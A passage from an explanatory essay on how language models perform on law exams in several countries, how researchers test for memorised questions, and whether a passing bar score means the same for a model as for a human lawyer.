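For *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) collected 16,493 multiple-choice questions on law from Taiwanese exams in 18 professional fields, including the civil service and the police. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 81%, close to the 70% to 80% they estimate a human candidate needs. All thirteen models they tested got the same 290 questions wrong, many of them about obscure statutes. One concerns a father who gave one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a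 shop, then died leaving 3 million. Most of the models split the 3 million equally. But under Taiwan's Civil Code, the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, so the estate is worth 4.5 million and the son who studied receives 2.25 million.

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the highest-scoring candidates on Indian law exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers' average on all four multiple-choice exams, two for admission to law school and two for recruiting judges in Delhi. On one of the judicial exams, Gemini averaged 182.5 out of 200, against 162.7 for the top scorers.

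### Written answers

Juvekar and colleagues also tested three models on the exam that Indian lawyers must pass to file cases at the Supreme Court. They paired each model's answers with those of the exam's top scorer in 2023 and asked five lawyers who held the qualification to grade both without knowing which was which. All five gave the human a higher total. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, averaging 203 points over three papers to the human's 228, and three of the five graders preferred its paper on professional ethics. The researchers left out the fourth paper, on drafting, because an examiner found that a trial answer from Gemini breached the court's required format so often that it was "not evaluable".

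This is a high standard because the model had to beat the year's best candidate. The blinding was also imperfect. Graders complained of answers that sounded like AI, and some answers opened with phrases such as "In my capacity as a legal AI". A grader who guessed that a script came from a machine may have marked it down for that. But graders also complained that the models left out controlling precedents, cited cases without explaining why they mattered, and padded their answers, and these more specific complaints are harder to attribute to prejudice.

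*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the test closest to real exam conditions. The researchers entered three models for Poland's 2025 exam to select members of the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The team hadn't seen the questions, worked to the candidates' time limits and submitted the models' first attempts without corrections. The official jury marked the answers. On the written part, which asks for a full judgment on a set of facts, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and a small Polish model called Bielik 8. The pass mark was 50. GPT-4.1 earned 18 of the 20 points for the form of its judgment, but all three models got zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, even though each could search a database of Polish law.

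Japanese law professors were about as severe. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had seven of them grade 189 answers that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave to questions from the written bar exam. The average was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam a score below 25 means instant failure. The best set-up, Claude 3 Opus given sample answers and the relevant statutes, averaged 37. A law graduate who checked the citations found that 295 of the 441 references to precedents and 381 of the 2,575 references to laws were false.

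Models reached a professional standard in writing only in the Taiwanese study, where their essays were graded by other models and not by people. Five of the thirteen models that Chen and colleagues tested reached the bar exam threshold on essay questions. None reached the much higher threshold for judges and prosecutors, and the top 3% of human candidates beat the best model by more than 100 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were both among the models tested, marked the models' essays against the official list of required points, while human examiners had marked the human candidates' essays. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can't settle whether models would outscore law graduates if people graded both. The Polish study also gives reason for caution about model grading. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the three judgments as well, and its marks often differed from the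 jury's.

None of these written tests included a model released in 2026. GPT-4.1, which failed the Polish judgment, scored 67 on the Japanese multiple-choice exam, where Opus 5.5 later scored 173. Written answers may have improved as much since then, or much less. Nobody can be confident that current models would still fail until qualified people grade their essays.

### Looking for the questions in the training data

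Exam boards publish old papers, and students discuss them online. The internet text used to train a model may therefore include both the questions and the answers, which researchers call contamination. It matters because a model could get a high score by memorising the answers, without having the ability that the exam is supposed to test.

A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using substring matching. It removed all spaces and symbols from the text, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question, and searched the training data for an exact copy of any of them. If it found one, it discarded the question and recalculated the score.

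In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called this method brittle because it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten words. Suppose someone has posted a bar exam question online but changed Smith to Jones and a 40-acre farm to a 60-acre one. Any stretch that includes a changed detail will no longer match. If four out of five possible stretches include one, all three samples will include one about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and the check will pass a question that the model has effectively seen. It would miss a paraphrase or a translation almost every time.

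Developers could instead compare questions by meaning, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. They would then have to decide how similar is too similar, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no objective answer. Outsiders can't run either check on most commercial models because the companies keep their training data secret.

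### Comparing old questions with new ones

Outsiders can check for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more text. A model that has memorised answers should do well on the earlier questions and worse on equally hard later ones.

The clearest case of memorisation comes from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from the site, and it solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 but 0 out of 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021, so they ran their own test on problems from that year. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to its contest, which it could only have done from memory because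 it had no internet access. Memorisation did not affect OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because the company had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly.

They couldn't repeat the test for the professional exams because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date. They suspected that most were contaminated but assumed that the bar exam was newly written. This was true of the essay questions, which were newer than the training cutoff, but the multiple-choice questions came from past papers, and their only protection against contamination was OpenAI's substring check.

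Later studies have compared old and new questions from the same exam. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except for Codeforces and for Japan, where scores are points out of 175.

| Exam | Model | Older questions | Newer questions | Could the model have seen the newer ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, easy problems | GPT-4 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No |
| LSAT | GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | No, by its stated cutoff |
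| LSAT | Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.7 | No, by its stated cutoff |
| LSAT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 96.1 | No, by its stated cutoff |
| LSAT | Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 100 | No, by its stated cutoff |
| Taiwanese legal exams, 2020 and 2024 | Llama-Taiwan-70B | 64.6 | 62.3 | Probably not most of them |
| Taiwanese legal exams, 2020 and 2024 | Breeze-7B | 39.8 | 39.8 | Probably not most of them |
| Japanese bar exam, 2019–2023 and 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 69 to 94 | 88 | Possibly |
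| Polish appeal chamber, earlier years and 2025 | GPT-4.1, no database | 77.9 | 72.0 | No |

No other comparison in the table shows a drop like the one on Codeforces. The LSAT comparison is the most convincing evidence against memorisation, because the models' scores are high and the new test, from April 2025, came after every model's stated cutoff. If the models had mainly been recalling answers to the older tests, which were available before their cutoffs, their scores should have dropped on the new one, but two of the four models in the table did better on it.

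With the reasoning phase switched off, Claude Opus 4 scored 95.4% on the old LSAT questions and 90.9% on the new ones, while GPT-5 scored 95.5% and 93.5%. These gaps could reflect a little memorisation, since a model that has to answer at once might rely more on having seen a question before. But the difference is only three or four questions out of 77 for Opus 4 and one or two for GPT-5, so it may be chance.

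The six-point drop on the Polish exam is no better evidence of memorisation. The 2025 test had only 50 questions, so a drop of that size could easily be chance, and the examiners told the team that difficulty had varied between years. GPT-4.1's score fell further, from 88.4% to 74%, when it used the team's most elaborate system for searching the law. The team had chosen that system because it did best on the old papers, so it may have suited the quirks of those papers. That would inflate the earlier score even if the model had never seen any of the questions.

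Steady accuracy across exam years can also be uninformative, because a model that had memorised every year's answers equally well would show the same pattern as one that had memorised none. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely in Taiwan because accuracy barely changed between the 2020 and 2024 exams, but most of the models they tested came out in late 2024 or 2025 and could have been trained on all five years' papers. The two Taiwanese models in the table provide better evidence, since their developers released them in March and April 2024, probably before most of that year's exams.

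The Japanese check covers only the open model on which Shin built XLaw-JP-27B. That model's scores vary by 10 to 16 points from run to run, enough to hide a modest effect, and it was released after the 2026 exam took place. Shin reports no such check for Claude Opus 5.5, which achieved the most striking scores, 171 and 173. The 2026 exam had been public since the middle of the year. Those two scores are therefore less reliable than the LSAT results, although it would be surprising if memorisation alone had put a model so far above the pass mark on an exam only a few months old.

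All of these comparisons rely on cutoff dates that developers state and outsiders can't verify. A newly written exam avoids the problem, as in Poland, where the models answered questions that the team hadn't seen. Keeping the questions private also avoids it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the US medical licensing exam using paywalled questions, which made memorisation less likely. Both approaches cost more than downloading an old paper, and a private exam stops being private once someone leaks it or a company trains on the questions testers have sent to its model.

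### Changing the question

Another test for memorisation is to change a question in ways that would make little difference to a person who understood it, and see whether the model still answers correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Melanie Mitchell, who changed some details of a business-school exam question and found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, no longer got it right. A reader who tried the same question on GPT-4 reported correct answers every time. Both trials were informal, and Narayanan and Kapoor called for a proper experiment.

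Ku's LSAT study ran a larger test of this sort by shuffling the answer options on the 1,037 older questions. GPT-5's score moved from 98.8% to 98.7%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 97.2% to 97.0%. A model that had memorised only the letter of each correct answer would have done far worse. Shuffling is a mild test, however, because it can't catch a model that has memorised the wording of the correct answers, which stays the same.

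Replacing the right answer is a stricter test. A researcher can take a medical question, delete the correct treatment from the options and put "none of the other answers" in its place. This removes the answer a model might recognise, so the model should need to work out that the correct treatment is missing. The change also makes the question harder for everybody. A doctor can often pick out the best treatment on sight, but must now rule out every remaining option. A drop in a model's score therefore shows memorisation only if it is larger than the drop would be for people who had never seen the original question.

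A model's results can suggest memorisation even when the questions haven't been changed. Chen and colleagues also had models predict sentences in real criminal cases from Taiwan. Llama-Taiwan-8B, a small model, predicted 57% of prison terms to within three months, although it had the worst essay results of the thirteen models and got only 45% of the multiple-choice questions right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on the multiple-choice questions, predicted 50% of prison terms that closely. The researchers attribute the small model's result to the many court judgments in its training data. It could have remembered those cases, or it could have learned the usual sentence for each crime in Taiwan, which is closer to what an experienced clerk knows.

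### Degrees of memorisation

It is often unclear whether a model has memorised an exam answer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe memorisation as a spectrum, because a model trained on so much text has always seen something close to the question it is asked. At one end, it has read the exact question and its answer. Further along, it has read the same question with other names, then different questions that turn on the same rule, and finally only the rule, in a textbook. Most people would call the first two cheating if a candidate had arranged them, while the last two are how candidates normally prepare.

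Shin's work with GPT-4.1 shows how much a model can gain from training on past papers. Training it on the papers from 2019 to 2023 raised its score on the 2024 paper from 67 to 92, before it did any checking of its own answers. The training included no questions from the 2024 paper. When Shin instead trained the model on a larger set of single true-or-false statements taken from bar exam questions, it scored 64, slightly worse than with no extra training. Practice with the exam's format apparently helped far more than extra exposure to its legal content. Human candidates work through past papers for the same reason, but this means a model can gain 25 points on an unseen exam without learning much law.

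The models' LSAT scores held up on questions they hadn't read, but they had surely read thousands of similar ones. Exam writers stick to a narrow range of question types, and Chen and colleagues suspect that Taiwanese examiners also avoid recently changed or disputed law, to be fair to candidates. A new exam written this way can rule out copied answers, but it will rarely require a model to depart from what it has read.

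Changing the law could help show whether a model is relying on memorised answers. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, LawShift, which tests whether models can apply amendments to China's criminal code. Leading models of the time tended to fall back on the old version of the law, which they had learned in training. A model may therefore give a memorised answer even to a question it has never seen.

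## Does a bar exam score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

Bar examiners claim that someone who fails probably lacks knowledge and skills that a new lawyer needs, not that everyone who passes will be a good lawyer. Even this modest claim relies on facts about the people who take the exam, such as their three years of law school, that aren't true of a language model. The same score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability to practise law than about a person's, though it is still some evidence.

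### From exam answers to a licence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. Testing specialists judge it by whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from the scores, so the same exam can support one conclusion well and another poorly. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an article by No More Marking, an organisation that assesses pupils' writing, applies this idea to chatbots that pass exams. It borrows the principle from Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational testing, that an exam is a small sample of behaviour and its scores are useful only if they support conclusions about something larger.

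For the bar exam, the larger thing is readiness to practise law. Kane (2009), who spent eight years as research director at NCBE, which writes the exam, describes the case for the exam as a chain of inferences from a candidate's score to a conclusion about readiness. Written out in full, it has four steps:

- From answers to a score: graders have to mark the answers accurately and consistently.
- From the score to the subject: 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks have to stand in for all the law and skills on the syllabus.
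- From the subject to practice: knowing the law and applying it on paper have to matter for solving clients' problems.
- From practice to a licence: the pass mark has to keep out people who would put clients at risk, without keeping out many who could do the job.

If any of these steps is doubtful, so is the conclusion. Kane has good evidence that the scores are consistent. He puts the reliability of the multiple-choice half, the MBE, at about 0.9, where 1 would mean that two versions of the exam ranked candidates identically and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The written half reaches about 0.7, and the whole exam slightly more than 0.9. But scores can be consistent without measuring what they are meant to measure. The figures also apply only to human candidates. Reliability depends on how the random error in the scores compares with the differences between the people taking the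 test, and a group of language models may differ from one another much more or much less than a group of law graduates.

Kane makes only a limited claim about the later steps, that competence in the tested skills is necessary for practice but not sufficient. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it doesn't make someone an effective lawyer. Kane doesn't claim that candidates with higher scores will do better work than those who barely pass. Other licensing requirements cover some of what the exam leaves out. Law schools assess skills that take longer to demonstrate, and state bars check each candidate's character for problems such as a history of dishonesty. A language model that takes the exam has not been through these other checks.

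### How well bar scores predict good lawyering

Kane gives three reasons for not judging the exam by how well lawyers do later. No clear definition of success covers all kinds of legal work. The available measures, such as income and disciplinary records, depend more on character than on legal skill. People who fail never get to practise, so researchers can't compare their work with that of people who pass. A testing column in The Bar Examiner adds that lawyers may develop problems years later, under stresses that didn't exist when they took the exam. Examiners therefore rely mainly on experts to judge whether the questions cover what new lawyers need.

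Other researchers have tried to check the scores against lawyers' actual work. That requires a measure of good lawyering, and the best-known one was developed by two Berkeley professors, Shultz and Zedeck. *Identification, Development, and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering* (2008) describes how they interviewed hundreds of lawyers, students, academics, judges and clients and arrived at 26 factors in good lawyering. They built a five-point scale for each factor, with examples of good and bad behaviour, using ratings from more than 2,000 Berkeley graduates. Their slides, *Lawyer Effectiveness Before, During and After Law School*, group the factors into eight categories. A written exam can test reasoning and some research and communication, but it can hardly test conflict resolution, client relationships or working with others.

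Shultz and Zedeck then looked for tests that predicted these ratings among 1,148 participants, most of them Berkeley graduates. LSAT scores predicted first-year law grades but were little use in predicting most of the 26 factors. A questionnaire about participants' life history did better, with correlations in the 0.2s and 0.3s for 24 of the factors (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A test of what participants would do in difficult work situations had correlations between 0.1 and the low 0.2s. They didn't look at bar exam scores.

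In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Kwon, Gordon and colleagues filled that gap using the same scales. They contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had joined the Nevada bar after taking its exam between 2014 and February 2020, and 524 took part. Nevada used the MBE and the same type of drafting tasks as the Uniform Bar Exam, but wrote its own essay questions. Participants rated themselves on five factors and named supervisors, colleagues and a judge who could rate them on all 26.

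The table shows how ratings changed with participants' results on their first attempt, after adjusting for age, gender, race, time since the exam and the wave of the survey. The first row compares people who passed with people who failed, and the others show the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher. All figures are percentages, with 1% equal to 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

| First-attempt result | Self-rating | Colleagues | Supervisors | Judges | Most variation explained in any group's ratings |
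|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | +1 | +1 | +5 | +6 | 12 or less |
| Total score | +1 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 12 or less |
| Multiple choice | +2 | 0 | +2 | +3 | 10 |
| Drafting tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| Essays | +1 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 2 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the exam has little practical value for predicting who will be an effective lawyer. An account in Nevada Lawyer (2023) calls the relationship between MBE scores and effectiveness "negligible, although positive".

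"Negligible" may be too harsh. Explaining 12% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), and the MBE's 10% corresponds to about 0.32. These are the highest figures from any group of raters, before any adjustments, so the typical relationship is weaker. But Shultz and Zedeck thought correlations in the 0.2s and 0.3s made a compelling case for further research on new admission tests. Large effects were also unlikely because nearly all the ratings fell between three and five, a range in which a 0.2-point rise in a judge's rating covers a tenth of the distance.

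The sample probably also hides part of the relationship, because everyone in it had eventually passed the exam. If the exam does keep out the least competent candidates, a study of practising lawyers will miss most of that benefit. Kwon and colleagues point out that 84 participants had failed at first, and that about half of them still received average or better ratings. But those 84 later passed, perhaps after learning more law, and may differ from people who never pass. Participants also chose their own raters, and few people would nominate someone who thinks badly of their work.

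Studies of professional discipline give a similarly weak result. Kwon and colleagues cite research on 7,256 Tennessee lawyers in which those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. *Predictors of Bar Passage*, a research page from AccessLex, a US legal education non-profit, summarises a California study in which lawyers with lower bar results were also more likely to face discipline. The results had "only modest predictive power", and the researchers didn't claim that low scores caused misconduct.

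*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) comes closer to testing cause and effect. Until the 1980s, four US states let graduates of some law schools practise without taking the bar exam. In the first decade of their careers, lawyers who had skipped the exam received public sanctions at about the same rate as those who had passed it. But discipline is a crude measure of competence. Only about a quarter of 1% of US lawyers were disciplined in 2019, and a lawyer can do poor work for years without receiving a formal complaint.

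People who are good at the job can also fail the exam. Kwon and colleagues describe an experiment by Foster, who gave a simulated MBE to 16 practising attorneys named "super lawyers". None reached a passing score, and the most experienced got the fewest questions right. They had no reason to study or try hard, and 16 is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that successful lawyers forget much of what they learned for the exam.

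Since July 2026, some states have used the NextGen bar exam, a replacement that puts less weight on memorised doctrine and more on practical skills. It still covers eight law school subjects and keeps versions of the multiple-choice questions and drafting tasks, so Kwon and colleagues expect their findings to apply to it too. Their work also influenced the debate in Nevada, according to UC Law SF (2025), the law school that employs one of the researchers, David Faigman. A commission for the state's supreme court proposed a multiple-choice exam after the first year of law school, then a drafting test and supervised practice.

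Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that no two-day written exam can test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate with opponents. For people, then, passing is a weak but probably real sign of readiness to practise.

### One test, two kinds of candidate

The life-history questionnaire predicted good lawyering better than the LSAT did, but even a perfect score by a language model would not be evidence of how well it does legal work. The model could easily pick the highest-scoring answers, but it has no life history to report. The questionnaire works only because, in people, certain experiences tend to go with certain abilities. Every exam relies on such links to some extent, although they are harder to see when the questions are about law.

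Psychologists have a condition for comparing scores across groups, called measurement invariance. Two candidates of equal ability should have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of a score given a candidate's ability and group, and the right side is its probability given ability alone. If the two are equal, candidates of the same ability are equally likely to get a given score, whichever group they belong to. A maths exam full of long word problems breaks this condition if some pupils are still learning the language, because they will tend to score lower than pupils who are equally good at maths but read the language well.

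Unequal average scores don't by themselves violate the condition. In 2021, the first-time pass rate for Black law graduates was 24 percentage points lower than for white graduates. The pass rates alone can't show whether that gap reflects unequal preparation, a flaw in the exam or both. But Merritt and colleagues think the exam rewards money as well as ability, because it favours candidates who can pay for a preparation course and study full-time for eight to ten weeks.

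Language models differ from people in more basic ways. A human candidate has to memorise thousands of rules, recall them under time pressure and stay alert for twelve hours, whereas a model was trained on an enormous amount of legal text and doesn't tire. More importantly, people who know enough law to pass have nearly always learned it at law school, where they also practised legal research, wrote longer pieces and argued about difficult cases. Their score is therefore a sign of abilities the exam doesn't test. A model can learn the law without that experience, so its score isn't the same evidence of those abilities.

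A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 70 of 100 law graduates are competent to start practising. The exam passes 90% of the competent ones and 40% of the others:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Not competent | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 who pass, 63 are competent, or 84%. Passing has therefore raised the probability that a graduate is competent from 70% to 84%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

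P(competent | pass) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.84

Now suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model could do a new lawyer's work. The model knows so much law that it would have a 95% chance of passing whether or not it could do that work:

P(competent | pass) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.20

How strongly a pass indicates competence depends on the ratio of the chance that a competent candidate passes to the chance that an incompetent one does. For the graduates, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25. For the model it is 1, so passing doesn't change the probability that it is competent. If "ability" means practical competence, the example also violates measurement invariance, because an incompetent graduate has a 40% chance of passing and an equally incompetent model has a 95% chance.

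### Questions that name the issue

Practical competence includes noticing which legal problem a set of facts raises, which lawyers call issue spotting. Clients describe what happened to them and rarely know which rule applies. Shultz and Zedeck's scale for analysis and reasoning includes choosing the legally significant facts and the categories of law that apply. Barros, Moore and Barros-King tested whether GPT-4 had this skill in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*. In August 2024 they gave it many of the bar questions from the original GPT-4 experiment, plus an essay exam and 98 multiple-choice questions from a first-year property course at Stetson University. GPT-4 did fairly well on the bar questions and poorly on the property essay.

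One part of the essay exam concerned an easement, a right to use someone else's land. Beth sells a plot called Whiteacre to Carl. The deed reserves a driveway across it for Abe, who owns the neighbouring plot, Blackacre. Carl later blocks the driveway, claiming that Abe's easement isn't valid. In most US states Carl is right, because a seller can reserve a right of way for herself but not for a third person such as Abe.

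Barros and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 three times, each time with a stronger hint:

- They first asked it to discuss the legal issues, as the exam did. GPT-4 listed things that might matter in any dispute over an easement, such as the wording of the deed and the intentions of the parties. It didn't mention the rule about third persons, and Barros and colleagues judged that the answer would have failed.
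- They then asked whether the easement was valid, and why. GPT-4 said that it appeared to be valid, and again missed the rule.
- Finally, they named the rule and asked how it applied. GPT-4 explained the rule well and recognised that reserving a driveway for Abe would normally break it. It then claimed an exception on the grounds that the driveway might benefit Beth's or Carl's land. In fact Carl's land bears the burden of the driveway, so GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion.

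The hints show two weaknesses. GPT-4 had learned the rule but didn't use it until someone named it, and then applied it wrongly. On another part of the exam, only the first weakness mattered. Anna agrees to sell Juliet a house, which burns before the sale is complete, and the question is whether Juliet must still buy it. Under the doctrine of equitable conversion, she generally must, unless the contract or a state law provides otherwise. GPT-4 missed the doctrine at first. When the question mentioned "risk of loss", GPT-4 listed the doctrine as a consideration but didn't apply it. Once the question named the doctrine, GPT-4 answered well.

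Bar exam questions usually contain this sort of help. In one sample MBE question, a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case because the court has no jurisdiction over her. The question uses the phrase "personal jurisdiction" repeatedly, and each of the four possible answers includes a legal reason, so the candidate chooses a reason instead of coming up with one. A sample essay question lists three objections to specific pieces of evidence and asks how the judge should rule on each. The drafting tasks supply the law and a memo that explains what to write. Barros and colleagues describe these tasks as close to an ideal example of what a language model does well.

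Barros and his coauthors conclude that no part of the exam puts much weight on issue spotting, but Kane wrote in 2009 that every part was meant to measure it. Barros has some inside knowledge, since he sits on the committee that drafts the performance tasks. If he is right, the omission matters much less for people than for machines. Law school exams, especially in the first year, test issue spotting heavily, so a graduate who passes the bar has usually shown the skill already, while GPT-4's bar result came with no such record.

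The multiple-choice results raise doubts about inferring knowledge of a subject from a bar exam score. GPT-4 got 54 of the 98 property questions right, or 55%, compared with about 76% on the MBE. Barros and colleagues say this would have been an extremely low score in the course. GPT-4 struggled most with less common topics, although the bar exam's syllabus generally covers the topics it missed. A law graduate with a good MBE score would probably have known more of them. GPT-4 may also have seen more bar questions than Stetson questions in training, which would have widened the gap.

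This is a small study of one subject, and the researchers knew whose answers they were marking. They also didn't give law students the same sequence of hints, which would surely have helped them too, so the experiment can't show how much more GPT-4 depended on hints. The best evidence of a difference is GPT-4's low mark on an exam that the course's students had to take without help.

The same paper reports that GPT-4o got 62 of the property questions right in January 2025 and GPT-5 got 92 in August 2025. GPT-5 also found the main issue in all three parts of the essay that Barros and colleagues discuss, without hints. On the easement, it identified the rule about third persons, noted that many modern courts have abandoned it, and explained that the result would depend on the state.

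GPT-5 wasn't consistent, however. The third part of the essay concerned three neighbours who had agreed never to put up satellite dishes. One of them, Lucy, later bought the house next door and sold it again, which ended the agreement between those two houses. GPT-4 had missed this and then, when told to consider it, wrongly said that the sale revived the agreement. GPT-5 got the point right the first time, but when Barros and colleagues ran the question again, it said that Lucy no longer owned any land there and probably couldn't sue, although she still owned her original house.

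Even GPT-5's better answer contained an error that Barros and colleagues seem to have overlooked. A minority of states award damages for breach of such agreements only if the owners made them as part of a land sale. These neighbours already owned their homes, so their agreement didn't meet that requirement. The researchers marked GPT-4 wrong for saying that it did. They called GPT-5's answer "quite good" although it made the same claim, so a fluent answer can hide a mistake even from experts who have just corrected it elsewhere.

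The weakness that the study found in GPT-4 had mostly disappeared by August 2025, and these tests predate every model released in 2026. The tests are still useful evidence about exams, because GPT-4 had a passing bar score for well over a year while it lacked a skill that lawyers consider basic.

### Shallow reasoning and borrowed expertise

Within days of GPT-4's release, Narayanan and Kapoor made a more general case against these comparisons in AI Snake Oil. They argued that familiarity with similar questions lets a model succeed with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. People use the deeper reasoning skills they develop for the exam in their later work, but a model that passes may have nothing comparable to use on an unfamiliar problem, such as the legal consequences of a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that tests designed for humans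 lack construct validity when applied to bots.

They also argued that the bar exam overemphasises subject knowledge and underemphasises practical skills, which are much harder to test. The exam therefore gives the most weight to what language models do best.

The argument about shallow reasoning has become less convincing since 2023. If models reason shallowly, they should do badly when they can't rely on familiar questions, but GPT-5 did well on property questions that GPT-4 had failed, and it found legal issues that nobody had pointed out to it. It may still have relied on similar problems from its training, since the issues were standard ones for a first-year course, but its reasoning is no longer obviously shallow. The argument about what the exam leaves out has held up better, because a test without clients or negotiations can't measure how a model would deal with them, however well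 it reasons.

Andreas Oranje, who runs the assessment programmes at NCBE, was "surprised and disappointed" after OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 hadn't got a perfect score. Oranje (2023) describes AI as a way of combining the judgements of many experts statistically. He reasons that anyone with access to all the legal expertise in the world should be able to work out the answers to a bar exam. He attributes the errors of systems like ChatGPT partly to their general training data, which mixes what experts have written with inaccurate material from everyone else.

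A law graduate who got three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions right would be above average, and an examiner wouldn't be disappointed. Oranje expected more of GPT-4 because of its access to information, and he didn't take its score as a measure of legal skill. In terms of measurement invariance, he assumed that a machine and a person of equal skill would get different scores.

Access to information can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3.5 had also learned from a vast amount of text and still failed the multiple-choice half, so something else must have improved between the two models. By the end of 2025, leading models were getting around 90% on similar questions, much closer to the result Oranje had expected.

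Oranje also asks who is responsible when an AI system's decision goes wrong, given that different parties may own the data, the algorithm and the application. This affects the final step, from practice to a licence. A state bar can suspend or disbar a lawyer who harms a client, but it has no equivalent sanction for a model. Even a model that did a new lawyer's work well therefore wouldn't fit the licensing system that the exam serves.

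### How much a machine's pass still counts

An article by No More Marking goes further than most critics, arguing that the fact that language models pass exams "doesn't tell us anything useful" until people know how they do it. It denies that sceptics are moving the goalposts, because examiners have always asked what they can conclude from a score and would ask the same about a human candidate.

The principle is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam, which shows that general fluency wasn't enough to pass and that GPT-4 had gained something. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose on bar-style questions and also on property questions and essays that gave no hints. Models' scores on many other tests have tended to rise together too. So when a new model does much better on the bar exam than an old one, it is reasonable to expect it to do better on other legal tasks.

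Bar exam scores support comparisons between models much more than comparisons between models and people. GPT-4 was a better legal reasoner than GPT-3.5, as their scores suggested. But GPT-4's score of 297 didn't show that it could do what a law graduate with the same score could do, and on the Stetson exam it couldn't.

The earlier calculation can be adapted to show how much confidence a pass might restore. The answer depends on how many incompetent models also pass. If half of them fail, as GPT-3.5 did, a pass is at most twice as likely from a competent model as from an incompetent one. Someone who initially gave a model a 20% chance of being competent could then raise that to at most about 33%. If models improve until 95% of incompetent ones pass, that limit falls to about 21%. A pass in 2023 was therefore stronger evidence of practical competence than a pass in 2026, when any leading model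 can be expected to pass.

A failure can be more informative than a pass. If a competent model would pass 95% of the time and an incompetent one only half the time, a single failure would cut the probability of competence from 20% to about 2%. This fits Kane's view that the exam is better at identifying people who aren't ready than at identifying good lawyers. Some competent people, like Foster's experienced attorneys, would fail because they had forgotten the rules. A model doesn't lose its legal knowledge through years of specialised practice, so its failure is stronger evidence of incompetence.

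No More Marking would prefer to give AI systems a trial period in the job, as employers do with new staff. Kane describes the difficulties of doing this with human candidates. Trainees tend to work in a narrow range of settings, rarely handle risky matters alone, and may have supervisors who are too harsh or too lenient. Their performance also varies greatly from one task to the next. He cites a study of medical students in which two examiners who each watched the same student with a different patient agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

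More realistic tests are possible, but they take a lot of work. Excess of Democracy, a blog on legal education, describes one that bar examiners tried in California in 1980. Over two days, 485 applicants acted as counsel in two simulated cases, interviewing actors who played clients, planning how to obtain evidence, writing briefs and cross-examining witnesses. Kane thinks that observing enough separate performances to judge each candidate fairly would be too expensive for routine licensing. A model would be easier to test in one respect, because it can attempt hundreds of written tasks in a day. Qualified people would still have to read the answers closely to mark them, as GPT-5's property answer showed.

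## Do models that pass exams also do professional work well?

Models now do some professional tasks about as well as experienced people if someone has already defined the task and supplied the necessary information. They are much less reliable at whole projects. In mid-2026, the best model tested on freelance projects matched the professional's work on about one in six, up from one in forty the previous autumn. A capable model can also fail to help because the person using it leaves out something important or doesn't check the answer.

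### Short answers to law students

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could answer the questions that first-year law students often bring to a professor's office after class. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular casebook, and 16 professors from 14 US law schools took part. The professors submitted questions, and the researchers chose 40: ten each on the content of a case or statute, a legal doctrine, how the law applied to invented facts, and the policy behind a rule.

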